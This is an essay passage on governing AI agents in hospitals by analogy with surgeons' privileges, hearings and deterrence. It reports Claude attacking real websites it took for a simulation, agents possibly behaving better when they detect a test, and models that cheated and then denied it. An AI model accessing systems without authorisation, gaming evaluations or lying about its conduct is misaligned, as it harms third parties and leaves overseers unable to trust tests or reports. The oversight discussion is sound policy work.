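A surgeon gets a hearing partly because a hospital that wrongly revokes her privileges may end her career. An agent has no career, but its developer loses money if the agent is suspended, and a small company could fail because of a mistaken report. Clinics and patients may also lose a service they depend on.

A hearing would also help to establish the cause. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own transcripts, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had connected it to the open internet. A hearing could consider both the partner's responsibility for the connection and the argument that the model should have recognised the systems it attacked as real. A register that recorded only "unauthorised access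 by Claude" would omit the misconfiguration. The two causes also need different remedies, because correcting the test would not change how the model behaves the next time someone makes such a mistake.

The hospital can suspend a suspect agent before the hearing, since there is little reason to leave it running while its developer prepares a defence. The panel would have better evidence than panels usually have about a surgeon, because it could run the disputed case hundreds of times on the same version of the agent and count how often the failure recurs. It would have to disguise these runs as ordinary work, in case the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

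### What replaces the fear of losing a career?

A surgeon knows she may lose her livelihood if she is careless or operates outside her privileges, but the threat of suspension gives a hospital no comparable influence over a software agent. Developers have to use training to change the agent's behaviour and technical controls to limit the damage. According to Fortune, when Anthropic disclosed Claude's actions on real websites, it said it was modifying Claude's training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

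Fear of career damage leads some surgeons to turn away high-risk patients and makes clinicians reluctant to report errors. Software might avoid these problems, but removing the fear does not guarantee honesty. Most of the models that AISI caught cheating denied it, even though they had no careers to protect.

Deterrence therefore has to target the people and companies behind the agent. Developers can be liable for harm or lose access to a market, and insurers can charge more after an incident. These threats are weaker than those a surgeon faces if the company is large and the fine is small. A stronger penalty would be to suspend all of a developer's clinical products if it hid a serious incident. But regulators might hesitate to do this, because it would also take agents away from clinics that had done nothing wrong.

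Hospitals could create some personal responsibility by requiring the executive who approved an agent to renew its privilege every year under his or her own name. The executive would then have a reason to read the error counts before signing.
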